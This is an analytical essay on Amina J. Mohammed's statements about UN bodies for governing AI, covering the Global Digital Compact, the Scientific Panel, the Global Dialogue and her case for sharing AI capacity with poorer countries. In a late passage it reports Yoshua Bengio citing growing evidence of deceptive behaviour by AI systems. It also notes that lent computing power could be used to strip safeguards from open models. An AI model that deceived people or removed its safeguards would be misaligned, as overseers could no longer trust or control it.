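# Amina J. Mohammed on United Nations bodies for governing AI

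## Her office, the UN bodies and her early statements

Amina J. Mohammed, a Nigerian, has been Deputy Secretary-General of the United Nations, its second-highest official, since 2017. Secretary-General António Guterres appointed her, and she works under him. In a speech that vLex reposted, she said that Guterres had asked her on taking office to coordinate the UN's development work behind the 2030 Agenda. That agenda centres on the seventeen Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which UN member states set in 2015 for the year 2030 and which range from hunger and schooling to gender equality. She therefore comes to AI from development policy. She usually asks what AI can do for the SDGs and who will miss out on it, and says much less about how AI systems work or fail. Her term and Guterres's both end on 31 December 2026, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Xinhua's *UN deputy chief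 denies intention of running for next secretary-general* (2026) quotes her telling reporters in July that she was not a candidate to succeed him.

### How the UN bodies followed from one another

The UN's current bodies for AI go back to 2020, when Guterres published his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, a plan for the UN's work on digital technology that said he intended to set up an advisory body on AI. According to CADE's *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body*, its members would include UN member states and agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups.

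Three years later, Guterres launched a smaller and more independent group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body). It had 39 experts from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They worked for twelve months from 26 October 2023 and served in a personal capacity, so nothing they wrote bound a government. At the launch, Guterres told reporters that their recommendations would feed into negotiations on a proposed Global Digital Compact, according to *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*. Their final report, "Governing AI for Humanity", came out in September 2024.

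The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital technology among UN member states. They adopted it in September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York, as an annex to a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future, according to IISD's *Summary report, 22–23 September 2024* (2024). A few days later, in *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting*, Mohammed credited the Advisory Body with many of the ideas in the Compact. The body's final report appeared only days before the summit, so if the experts shaped the text, they probably did so mostly through their interim report and consultations.

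In the Compact, governments agreed to create two more bodies. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 with a single resolution, which UNICC's *Shaping AI for Impact* lists as A/RES/79/325. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), 40 experts who assess evidence on AI for governments. Guterres announced their appointment at a summit in New Delhi in early 2026, according to UN India's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

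The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a recurring UN meeting. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) lists the participants as governments, technology companies, academics and civil society. Guterres launched it in September 2025, and it first met in full in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the timeline in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). In remarks published by the United Nations, Guterres told the delegates that the Panel's co-chairs had their first report ready for that meeting.

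### What she said before 2024

Mohammed was speaking about AI well before any of these bodies existed. Her earliest known remarks on it date from 11 October 2017, when she opened a joint meeting of two UN bodies that deal with economic matters. IISD (2017) reports that she began by asking Sophia, a robot built by Hanson Robotics, how the UN could help people without internet or electricity. In her speech (*Deputy Secretary-General Urges Public-Private Leveraging of Technology, Avoiding Pitfalls*), she asked what it would take to make AI "a force for good" and warned that badly managed technology would deepen existing inequalities. Most of her examples had little to do with AI. She described an app in Zambia that matches farmers' surplus crops with buyers, drones that plant seeds, and software that lets governments build roads with local labour instead of heavy machinery. She wanted support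 for workers who lose their jobs to technology. She claimed only a modest role for the UN, as a place for discussion and mutual learning, and proposed no new institution.

Two years later she was more specific, at an in-person event in New York called "Advancing the Global Goals with Artificial Intelligence". AI for Good's *Advancing the global goals with artificial intelligence* prints an adapted text of her remarks. She listed the risks of wider inequality, discrimination and persecution, political manipulation, plausible false information and disruption of the job market. She used the example of the seed-planting drone again, this time as a warning. She said it could turn a subsistence farmer into an entrepreneur with crops to sell, but a dozen of the same drones on a larger farm nearby could put hundreds of people out of work. She added that in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, job losses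 may lead to deaths.

She also set out three roles for the UN. It would use AI in its own work, chiefly for prediction. It would support innovation and digital public goods (software and data that anyone may use) in areas that matter for the SDGs. It also had "an obligation" to use its power to convene governments and set norms in support of legal and ethical frameworks for AI worldwide. This last role goes well beyond what she had claimed for the UN in 2017.

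The printed remarks are undated, but she said that fewer than eleven years remained until 2030, and a United Nations listing includes the event among her appearances of late September 2019. A neighbouring entry there, the United Nations' *Access to Timely, Relevant, Disaggregated Data Remains Major Hurdle* (2019), dates from 25 September, but the exact day of the AI event remains unconfirmed.

The title caused some confusion because an event of the same name took place a year later, and she sent it a video message. The UN library's entry for the message, *Powerful Technologies Must Be Guided by Human Values, Solidarity, Intelligence* (United Nations, 2020), dates it to 24 September 2020. In the message, she backed an AI advisory body, three years before one existed.

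In *Deputy Secretary-General's video message on the occasion of the Event*, Mohammed began with the pandemic, which in her view had shown both what technology can do and how badly some people lack access to it. She said AI could speed up progress on many of the SDGs through new solutions, more efficient use of resources and better decisions based on large amounts of data. She also warned that AI can perpetuate bias and inequality without anyone intending it, and that people can deliberately use it to violate human rights or to build applications that hurt individuals and societies. She proposed informed dialogue among governments and others, and capacity-building, which is help for countries to acquire the skills, data, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI. She said poorer countries needed this help most.

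She then presented the advisory body as a means to those remedies. She described it as Guterres's intention, listed its subjects as "inclusion, coordination and capacity-building", and said she was encouraged that the event was contributing to it. Her support was mild and dutiful. She did not argue that the UN was the right place for such a body or mention binding rules. Another UN official, Hochschild (2020), presented the same plan to a conference that December in *Opening remarks Mr Fabrizio Hochschild*, so it was the standing position of Guterres's staff rather than a special cause of hers.

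Digital Watch's *Accelerating progress towards the SDGs with AI* (2020), a second report from the same day, summarises her contribution to a session with Google executives, which was separate from the video message. She spoke there about social protection, education, health and the climate. The summary includes nothing about bias or an advisory body.

In April 2021 she warned the General Assembly that the digital divide could become "the new face of inequality", according to Global Issues' *Don’t let the digital divide become ‘the new face of inequality’* (2021). She said that AI and blockchain were opening new opportunities but also carried risks, including exclusion, and that 3.7 billion people were still offline, most of them women and most in developing countries.

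By September 2023 chatbots had put AI in the headlines, and Mohammed spoke about it in two conversations in one week. The first was a livestreamed discussion at UN headquarters on 22 September. GZERO Media's *Staving off "the dark side" of artificial intelligence* gives no year, but the company's account of the whole discussion, *Can data and AI save lives and make the world safer?*, mentions recent disasters in Hawaii, Morocco and Libya, all of which happened in August and September 2023. Mohammed said the potential benefits of AI are enormous and "so is the dark side". She also complained that "where there is leadership, there's not much power", while those with power struggle to lead.

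She named nobody in that remark. She may have meant the leaders of four of the Security Council's five permanent members, who had stayed away from the General Assembly that week and whose absence she called "disappointing" four days later. She could as easily have meant technology companies.

The second occasion was a press briefing on 26 September, where a reporter asked her about AI. According to Arab News' *AI needs ‘guardrails’* (2023), she said AI had "massive potential" for the SDGs but needed guardrails, and that everyone was saying the UN was the place to discuss them. She called this "good news for us". The claim is firmer than anything in the 2020 message, though she attributed it to others and was open about the UN's stake in it. Arab News also has her saying that AI had come up in the Assembly's general debate for the first time that year, which is wrong, though the error could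 be hers or the reporter's. According to The Washington Times (2023), Guterres had recalled a week earlier that he raised AI in his 2017 Assembly speech, when two other leaders also mentioned it.

A month after the briefing, Guterres launched the Advisory Body that she had supported in 2020. No statement by her on the launch has turned up. The entries for that week in *Latest Statements*, the UN's list of her speeches, concern a European investment forum, the funding of UN country coordinators and a climate meeting. The list also omits both of her September remarks on AI, so the lack of an entry on the launch is only weak evidence that she kept silent.

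### Whose views the texts express

Most of these texts are official speech, and the UN labels them with some care. "As delivered" marks what she said, and "as prepared for delivery" marks a script from which she may have departed. "Delivered on behalf of the Secretary-General" means that she was reading for Guterres. Not every record of a speech includes its label. In September 2023 she closed a session of the General Assembly with a speech that the UN press office marked as delivered for Guterres (Mohammed, *Member States Should Commit to Using General Assembly as ‘a Proving Ground’*). The official minutes (United Nations, *General Assembly Seventy-seventh session, 100th plenary meeting*, 2023) print the same speech as a statement by the Deputy Secretary-General, so anyone quoting from them alone would credit her with his text.

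The UN lists 1,100 statements by her, at least two a week over her time in office. Staff must have drafted a large share of them, and drafters reuse approved sentences.

In her message of September 2024, Mohammed called the Compact "the first truly universal agreement" on the international governance of AI. Guterres had already used the phrase at the Summit of the Future, before she sent her message. His remarks there, *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) at the Summit of the Future*, cover the universal agreement, the Panel and the Dialogue, common technical standards, and support for AI capacity in developing countries, in that order. Her message appears to be a rearrangement of his text, with nearly the same sentences in a different order. Capacity in developing countries moves from last place to second, and a stray colon after it introduces the Panel and the standards as though they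 were items under that heading. Guterres used the phrase again that December in *Digital Technology Must ‘Serve Humanity*, his address to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy. A year after the summit, he was still using it, without the "truly", in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*.

So the phrase is good evidence of how Guterres and his staff wished to present the Compact, but it does little to show that Mohammed had considered whether the agreement really was universal. Her version also leaves out the Dialogue, which probably reflects the meeting's agenda more than any doubt she had about it, since China and Zambia had called the meeting to discuss capacity-building. She also complained that AI capacities sit with "a handful of powerful companies" and even fewer countries, but Guterres had said much the same about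 AI expertise when he launched the Advisory Body.

Some of the message seems to be her own. She said that the leaders of AI companies are "exclusively men" and warned that their algorithms could reinforce gender bias. A year earlier, answering reporters without a script, she had told governments that it was wrong to send all-male delegations to the UN. Guterres said nothing similar about AI companies in his summit speech or at the Advisory Body's launch. Since she raised the absence of women in both prepared and unscripted remarks, and he did not raise it in his speeches on AI, it is reasonable to treat it as her own emphasis. The evidence is weaker for her worry about who loses work to new technology, because she raised it, including in relation to drones, in formal speeches in 2017 and 2019.

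## Her case for sharing AI with poorer countries

Mohammed made her fullest case for sharing AI in two texts from 2024. The first is a speech to a special meeting on AI of the Economic and Social Council, the UN body for economic and development policy. The United Nations published it, undated, as *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs)*. She probably gave it that spring, because in it she welcomed the "zero draft" of the Compact (the first version put to governments) and looked ahead to the September summit. The second is her message to the meeting on capacity-building that China and Zambia called in late September.

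Her argument, pieced together from the two texts, is that AI can speed up progress on the SDGs, but a few companies and countries hold the means to build and use it, and its harms fall mostly on people who are already badly off. Countries should therefore cooperate to spread those means.

### The premises and a missing step

She told the Council that AI was already saving energy, improving medical diagnosis, monitoring biodiversity and widening access to education. In September she said it could help accelerate "nearly 80 per cent of the SDGs". She had said in the spring that the benefits must not all go to "those who are already way ahead". The risks she listed that day included lost jobs, discrimination and misinformation. In September she added that, without guardrails, AI would once again hit the most vulnerable hardest.

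Mohammed said more about remedies in her spring speech. She said fair access includes data and computing power as well as finished tools, and requires technology transfer. She wanted lifelong education for vulnerable groups, retraining for workers and courses for government officials. She also recommended locally generated data and "data commons", which are shared pools of data governed by common rules. In September she proposed linking AI centres across continents to pool expertise and training data. She also said the capacity gap disadvantages women and girls as well as developing countries, because too many women and girls lack the schooling that leads to a career in AI.

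Mohammed's view of biased data shifted between the two texts. In the spring, she warned governments against taking today's models and data sets, with discrimination "baked into them", and hoping "that they will rescue the SDGs". In her September message, she said AI had "the potential to help rescue the SDGs". She still mentioned biased algorithms, but no longer as a reason to doubt that AI could help. The spring argument is stronger because, if existing systems carry the biases of the places that built them, poorer countries need a role in making the data and models as well as cheap access to them.

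The claim about uneven risks is less clear-cut for jobs. Drawing on research from the International Monetary Fund, the Advisory Body's experts wrote that rich economies are more exposed to AI but better prepared for it. Poorer countries may therefore not face the most disruption, though they have fewer resources to deal with it.

Her conclusion does not quite follow from her three premises. Someone could accept them and still expect companies to sell cheap access everywhere, or rich governments to help the countries they already support. Mohammed needed to show that both would leave countries out, but she did not try to in either text. Guterres supplied the missing step in July 2025, in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*. He argued that in the countries with the least AI capacity, returns are often too low for the risk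 to attract enough private money. Regional schemes have gaps too. A $60 billion fund announced at an African summit might cover all 54 African countries, but 48 vulnerable states elsewhere could still get nothing.

### Where the 80 per cent comes from

Mohammed credited her figure to "recent studies" without naming any. The UN routinely repeats the figure, and its general page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives it as "around 80%". The source is probably *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, a 2020 paper in Nature Communications by Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues.

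The researchers looked for any published evidence that AI could help or hinder each of the 169 targets within the seventeen goals. They found evidence that it could help with 134 targets (79 per cent) and hinder 59 (35 per cent), so at least 24 targets are on both lists. One is target 1.1, on extreme poverty. AI can find poor areas in satellite images, but it can also raise the qualifications needed for jobs and so exclude poor people from them.

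Mohammed presented the 79 per cent as a share of goals, but it is a share of targets. If goals were counted instead, AI would both help and hinder all seventeen, because each goal has targets on both lists.

The ten authors, academics from several disciplines, served as the paper's experts themselves. They divided up the goals, searched the literature, had a colleague who had not taken part in the first analysis challenge each result, and talked until they agreed. A single published study was enough to put a target on a list. They accepted laboratory results, commercial applications and work in the field, and they counted as AI almost any software that perceives, predicts or decides.

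The 79 per cent is therefore the share of targets for which somebody had published at least one promising example. It does not measure how much AI would help, what it would cost, or whether the money would do more good spent on teachers or wells. When the authors gave less weight to anecdotal and speculative studies, the share of targets helped fell to 71 per cent and the share hindered to 23 per cent. They suspected they had undercounted the harms, since researchers and companies like to publish good news and harms can take years to show.

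Vinuesa and colleagues found only a handful of cases in which anyone had applied AI to SDG problems in countries without strong AI research, which makes the paper awkward to cite on behalf of poorer countries. They also worried that advanced farm equipment would widen the gap between small farmers and large producers. Mohammed expressed a similar worry about seed-planting drones in 2019.

The paper came out in January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT, so it was no longer recent by 2024. A new count might well find more targets on both lists. A modest version of her first premise, that AI can help with many development problems, seems safe. But the paper supports her second and third premises better than the first, which is the one she cited it for.

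### Seven recommendations, three of them about sharing

Mohammed took her concrete proposals from the Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), in which the experts recommended:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- a twice-yearly policy dialogue on AI governance
- a standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems
- a capacity development network
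- a global fund for AI
- a global framework for AI training data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest

The experts' best-known evidence on concentration is that developing countries host none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The experts call it a proxy in a footnote, because most such clusters lack graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that advanced AI needs. China also trains large models at home, so the claim can be true only if the list misses Chinese clusters or the experts did not count China as a developing country.

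Their funding figures, from the consultancy McKinsey, are easier to interpret. In a database of mostly American foundations, organisations in low- and middle-income countries received 10 per cent of the grants for AI projects on the SDGs between 2018 and 2023. Developing countries other than China had 7 per cent of the companies doing such work and received 3 per cent of the private investment in it.

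In her September message, Mohammed named the network, the fund and the data framework. Governments adopted none of these three in the form the experts had proposed, though they did take up the panel and the dialogue in the Compact.

The experts wanted to link training and research centres affiliated with the UN into a network. Centres with spare computing power would lend it, under agreed protocols, to researchers and social entrepreneurs who had none. The network would also train officials, run online courses, offer test environments for new applications and place promising people in universities or companies. The text of the recommendation does not mention women or girls, although Mohammed emphasised them.

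In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments merely encouraged "international partnerships" on AI capacity-building, though in a separate passage on digital skills they promised training aimed at women and girls. Guterres revived the proposal for a network in July 2025, when he invited states to offer centres. A year later, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), he said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres. This proposal has advanced the furthest of the three, but the nominations do not yet give researchers computing time.

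The fund was to collect money and donations in kind, such as computing time, from governments and companies, and spend them partly through the network. The experts called it unrealistic to promise computing power that even the richest countries struggle to get, and aimed only to put "a floor under the AI divide".

In the Compact, governments asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" instead of creating the fund. He responded with his report of July 2025, which sorts countries into five tiers. Countries in tier 0 have unreliable power and internet connections, few usable data sets, and almost no AI expertise. Guterres estimated that $1 billion to $3 billion could lift a group of them to tier 1 within two to four years. In tier 1 countries, universities or ministries have basic computing and run early trials.

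The UN's tracking page for this commitment, *Objective 5.9*, lists the submission of that report as the only milestone and marks it "Completed". Governments have thus formally kept their promise without putting any money into a fund.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres called for $3 billion, the top of his range, as UN News reported in *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). UN India (2026) quotes him as saying that this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund. No sign of those recommendations, or of any pledge, has turned up since, and his term is almost over. In November, participants at an AI safety summit in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of GPUs, which the fund was supposed to help pay for, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral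 framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

For the data framework, the experts wanted common definitions, standards for recording where training data comes from, and model contracts for sharing data across borders. They also proposed data trusts, in which a trustee manages data on behalf of the people it concerns. The framework would not create new legal rights over data.

In the Compact, governments asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, a UN body, to set up a working group on all data governance, of which AI training data is only one part. The group is to report to the General Assembly by the 81st session, which opened in September 2026. Whatever it recommends, governments would still have to negotiate the framework.

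### What this would mean for one country

In an imaginary tier 0 country, a university team and the agriculture ministry want a phone service that recognises crop diseases and answers farmers in their own language. The team would download an open model, one that its developers allow anyone to adapt, rather than build a large model from scratch. It would then train the model further on local photographs and recordings.

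If all three proposals existed as designed, the team could use computing time at a centre abroad through the network and send an engineer there to learn. The fund would pay for the computing and perhaps for collecting the recordings. A model contract from the data framework would let the team use crop photographs from a neighbouring country, and a data trust could hold the farmers' records so that no company could simply take them.

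Today the same team can still download the open model. It can take free courses through the AI Skills Coalition of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The ministry can ask the UN Development Programme to assess the country's readiness and UNESCO to help train officials. These services are useful but consist mostly of advice and teaching. The team would have to find a donor or pay a cloud company for computing time, and negotiate its own contract for the neighbour's photographs.

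The money would not go far either. The UN counts 92 states as vulnerable, meaning least developed, landlocked or small island countries. Split evenly, $3 billion would give each about $33 million, or roughly $8 million a year over four years. With $1 billion, each would get under $3 million a year. Guterres meant to start with a smaller group, so each country would get more. That could plausibly pay for skills, data and rented computing, but not for a national power grid. A phone service would not help farmers who are offline, as a third of humanity still is.

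### Objections

Money is the most immediate problem, because everything in the plan is voluntary. Franczak and Abrar (2026), in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*, describe a UN that Guterres said in January was at risk of "imminent financial collapse", while development aid is shrinking sharply. Some of the precedents in his financing report weaken the case for voluntary funding. He suggested that technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions, and compared this to the airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. But passengers cannot opt out of that charge, and it took almost two decades to raise less than Guterres wants for AI. The vaccine bonds he cited also rest on legally binding pledges from donor governments.

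Guterres's better precedent is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, so voluntary contributions can evidently reach that scale. But its donors could count the patients treated, and "minimum AI capacity" is much harder to picture. This may be why he pitched the plan as an investment that would open new markets, whereas Mohammed had appealed to solidarity.

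Another objection is that the UN already has bodies for this work. Guterres conceded that a rush of new schemes could duplicate administration and make funds compete with one another. The UN's Joint SDG Fund has a section for digital projects. The Advisory Body replied that this fund has little AI expertise, struggles to raise private money and does not always pay governments directly. Those limits are real but could equally justify repairing the existing fund. Guterres also proposed a forum where funders would compare plans and agree on how to measure results. It would need far less money than a new fund and deal with the overlap more directly.

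The hardest objection is that spreading AI also spreads the ability to misuse it. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France told the Security Council in September 2026 that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has harmful as well as peaceful uses.

One decent reply is that the proposals aim to build basic capacity, mostly for adapting models that anyone can already download, so they would add little to what a determined attacker has now. Another is that the fund was also meant to pay for safety testing, and a government with no AI specialists can hardly regulate AI or notice when someone misuses it.

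But lending out computing power for training AI models is different from running courses, because people can use it to strip the safeguards from an open model. The risk would depend largely on who may borrow the computing power and who checks what they do with it, which the experts left to future protocols. Mohammed told the Council in the spring that both the creators and the users of AI systems must be accountable. That is the right principle for a shared computing centre, but she didn't connect it to the access she was asking for in either text.

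## Her case for rules agreed by all states, and the panel and dialogue that followed

In 2024, Mohammed argued that all states should agree on rules for AI. She made this case in the same two texts, more forcefully in the first. Deciding who is accountable for a shared computing centre is a small example of the larger problem she raised.

### From harmonised regulation to exchanging good practice

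In her spring speech to the Economic and Social Council, Mohammed warned that AI could "exploit gaps in global governance". Its power, speed and impact were global, she said, so accountability had to be "part of the package". She therefore called for common standards and harmonised regulation, with human rights at the core of both. She said governments negotiating the Compact should show "more ambition, not less" and look beyond "narrow national interests". She was encouraged, she said, by the potential of the Advisory Body, then about halfway through its year of work, and by the safety initiatives that UN agencies were developing at regional, national and community level.

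Her reasoning is brief and skips a step. Medicines and toys also cross borders, and countries mostly regulate them at home, when someone wants to sell them there. A government can do the same with chatbots for children or software that decides who gets welfare payments. National rules fail when the source of the harm is out of reach. If a gang in one country runs a voice-cloning model on servers in a second and uses it to rob pensioners in a third, the third government can do little alone. Her argument is therefore stronger for harms like this than for those a government can regulate at home.

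The Advisory Body's experts were more careful, writing that the policy dialogue they proposed "does not mean global governance of all aspects of AI". They also gave reasons Mohammed left out: states might compete to offer the laxest rules, and a single incident might involve several jurisdictions.

By September, Mohammed was asking for less. In her message to the meeting on capacity-building, she called the UN "uniquely placed" to promote digital cooperation and help countries exchange best practices for capacity-building, a more modest role than writing the rules. She no longer asked for harmonised regulation or mentioned accountability. Instead, she praised the Compact as the first collective effort to reach "agreed interoperability standards".

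Harmonised rules are the same everywhere, while interoperable rules can differ but work together, as when one country accepts another's safety tests. Even the weaker claim overstated what governments had done. In the Compact, they called on standards organisations to collaborate on interoperable standards and promised to make their own approaches more compatible by sharing best practices.

The change probably had more to do with timing than with any loss of conviction. Governments were still negotiating in the spring, so she could push them. In September they had just finished, and a Deputy Secretary-General could hardly tell them a few days later that they had settled for too little.

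### Nothing known from 2025 or 2026

No statement by Mohammed about the Panel or the Dialogue has turned up from either year. She opened the Council's special meeting on AI in 2024, but others opened the next one, on 6 May 2025 (Gill, 2025, *Opening Statement at ECOSOC Special Meeting on Artificial Intelligence*). Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's envoy for digital technology, spoke after Bob Rae, the Canadian diplomat who then presided over the Council.

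Mohammed may well have attended the Dialogue, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, or spoken at one of the events around it. Citizen Portal, a website that publishes machine-written summaries of public meetings, covered a UN press briefing in late June. According to its summary, she was about to travel to Cairo and then to Germany, London and Geneva for meetings on the SDGs and AI.

### In what sense the Compact is universal

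The Compact is universal in that the General Assembly adopted it, and every UN member has a vote there. Unlike a treaty, it is not binding, so individual states did not have to sign or ratify it.

The wide membership does matter. The Advisory Body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. It found that 118 countries had joined none of the seven, including 48 of the 54 African states and 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific. All 29 states in the UN's Western group had joined at least one.

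Only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven agreements. This is weak evidence for Mohammed's case, because one of the agreements is a G7 statement that no other country could have joined. The 118 countries that had joined none are better evidence, because they are most of the world's countries.

The word "first" is harder to defend than "universal". The experts left three earlier texts out of their count because they came from the UN system. Two were General Assembly resolutions on AI from earlier in 2024, one of them about capacity-building. The third was the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. A film included in the UN's transcript of the Council's 2025 meeting describes the recommendation as applying to all 194 of UNESCO's member states. Governments refer to the recommendation in the Compact, and in 2024 they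 added the promise of the Panel and the Dialogue.

The states agreed on little else of substance about AI. In the Compact, they promised to assess where AI is heading, support compatible approaches, help build capacity, and promote transparency and human oversight. They did not say which AI systems need testing, who should test them, or what should happen if one fails. They promised to carry out the Compact while "respecting national policies and priorities", so a government that dislikes a provision can easily avoid it by citing its own policies. They also limited the whole agreement to the "non-military domain", so what Mohammed called a universal agreement on the governance of AI does not cover an army's targeting software.

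The more states an agreement includes, the harder it tends to be to secure firm obligations. Of the seven initiatives counted, only the drafting group for the Council of Europe's convention on AI was meant to produce a treaty, and it was much smaller than the General Assembly. In the spring of 2024, Mohammed asked for universal agreement and matching regulation, but governments gave her the agreement with very little of the regulation.

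### How independent the Panel is

Guterres opened a call for candidates in September 2025. More than 2,600 people applied, and UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them. In February 2026 Guterres sent the General Assembly his list of nominees, whose expertise ranged from machine learning and cybersecurity to public health and childhood development. The Assembly appointed them for three years, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres described the group as geographically diverse and gender-balanced.

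Members serve in a personal capacity, so no government or employer may instruct them. Guterres (2026), in *AI panel races against time*, told their first meeting on 3 March that they were independent even of the United Nations, and that "conflict-of-interest safeguards" supported this. Such safeguards matter a good deal in AI because a researcher may own shares in a company, advise it, or depend on it for grants and computing time. How well they work depends on what members must disclose and when they must stand aside.

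The weakest of these claims is that the Panel is independent of the UN. The three offices that screened the applicants also supply the Panel's secretariat, and Gill coordinates it, as Guterres explained in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. A reporter there pointed out that the Assembly had told Guterres to support the Panel "within existing resources", when the UN was close to running out of money. Guterres answered that he was sure funds could be found. Because the experts rely on the UN for staff and money, they might hesitate to say that a UN programme on AI was wasteful, even if officials do not tell them what to write.

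Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in person in Madrid in April, according to the Panel's website, and released a preliminary report on 1 July, only four months after their first online meeting. According to the United Nations (2026), the report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, security, human rights and child safety. Its main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do. The experts also said that governments need evidence to make good rules, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

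The co-chairs were blunter in their own comments on the report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. He said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm, either on their own or when used maliciously. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, said humanity will miss out on AI's potential gains if the world stays on its present course, because the forces driving the technology "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

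These statements are modest evidence of independence, because people controlled by governments or companies would be unlikely to make them. Gill's comment comes closest to Mohammed's concerns. He said the benefits of AI arrive where institutions, skills and data already exist, and that elsewhere it can displace workers and widen inequality. He also called these findings "independently verified", which is too strong for a preliminary report whose secretariat he coordinates. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

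### What the Dialogue can decide

According to the session notes in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the Assembly set up the Dialogue so that governments and others could discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned, and hold open and inclusive discussions. That mandate gives it no authority to adopt binding standards, inspect a company or punish anyone. Gill had already said at the Council's meeting in May 2025 that governments were "not yet speaking of top-down normative approaches".

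The Advisory Body's experts had proposed somewhat more than governments adopted, though they had not asked for a legislature either. They wanted two meetings a year, one focused on opportunities and the other on risks. They also suggested that states use the meetings to voluntarily share details of serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. Governments scheduled one session for 2026 and one for 2027, according to the United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*.

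The Geneva session seems to have produced discussion but no decisions. IISD reports that participants stressed science-based collaboration as the way to address problems of trust, fairness and access, and its summary includes no commitments by governments. No agreed outcome text has been found.

Guterres, who spoke at the opening, made the most specific proposals. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*, he named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Under safety, he called for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods for evaluating their risks. He also proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can reach, accept independent oversight of it, stop their systems from generating sexual images of children, and ensure that their systems connect a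 child in distress to a human being. Under red lines, he said that humans must make the high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing. These were requests that the delegates had no power to impose on companies.

Guterres also told the delegates that every country now had a seat at the table. This is a real change for the 118 countries in the Advisory Body's count, whose officials could question the Panel's co-chairs and hear the same evidence as everyone else. It still falls far short of the harmonised regulation that Mohammed had asked for two years earlier.

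### American opposition, enforcement and speed

The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, does not want the UN to govern AI. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said his government rejected efforts by international bodies to put AI under centralised control. The UN's *Meetings Coverage* for early 2026 mentions an American request about a vote on AI, apparently for a recorded vote on appointing the Panel. States often request recorded votes to put their objections on record. In September 2026 Guterres warned of AI's dangers after President Trump had played them down, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026).

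The Panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue hosts discussions, so the charge of centralised control doesn't fit either of them. It is a fairer objection to the harmonised regulation Mohammed wanted in the spring of 2024, since somebody would have to decide what that regulation contains. The United States has also cooperated on AI before. It had joined all seven of the initiatives that the Advisory Body counted, and two of them, the OECD and G20 principles, date from Trump's first term.

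If the United States stays out, though, the companies that matter most may ignore whatever the other states agree on. The best answer is probably commercial pressure. Those companies want to sell abroad, and if a hundred countries required the same safety test before letting a system into their markets, passing it might be cheaper than losing the customers. But those countries would have to be willing to turn a product away, and many of them have no other source of advanced AI.

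Enforcement is a problem even among states that support the UN's work. Rae, opening the Council's 2025 meeting, mocked the idea that a UN resolution could control technological change, saying "No, that's not going to happen." Defenders of the UN bodies can point to climate policy, as the Advisory Body's experts did when they compared the Panel and the Dialogue to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the UN's climate conferences. The comparison is a little generous, because the climate conferences bring together the parties to a treaty, who have obligations to discuss, while the Dialogue has no treaty behind it.

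A better reply is that common rules do not need a world regulator. States could agree on a test and leave each national authority to apply it and fine companies that fail. But countries without competent authorities could not take part, so Mohammed's case for common rules depends on her case for capacity-building. She made both cases in the same speeches but did not explain the connection.

Speed is another problem. Gill told the 2025 meeting about a presenter who had said that policy moves in cycles of sixty months while AI "is rewriting itself every six months". At that rate, AI would have rewritten itself more than three times in the 22 months between the Compact and the first session of the Dialogue, and an annual meeting would always discuss systems that companies had already replaced.

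The Panel can do better than that, since it plans thematic briefs between its main reports and took only four months to produce the first report. Some questions that governments need to settle also change slowly, such as who is liable when an AI system injures someone. But the Panel exists to assess evidence, so the dilemma it described also applies to its own work. If clear evidence tends to arrive too late, the Panel can warn governments about this, but they will still have to act before they are sure.

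### The position in late 2026

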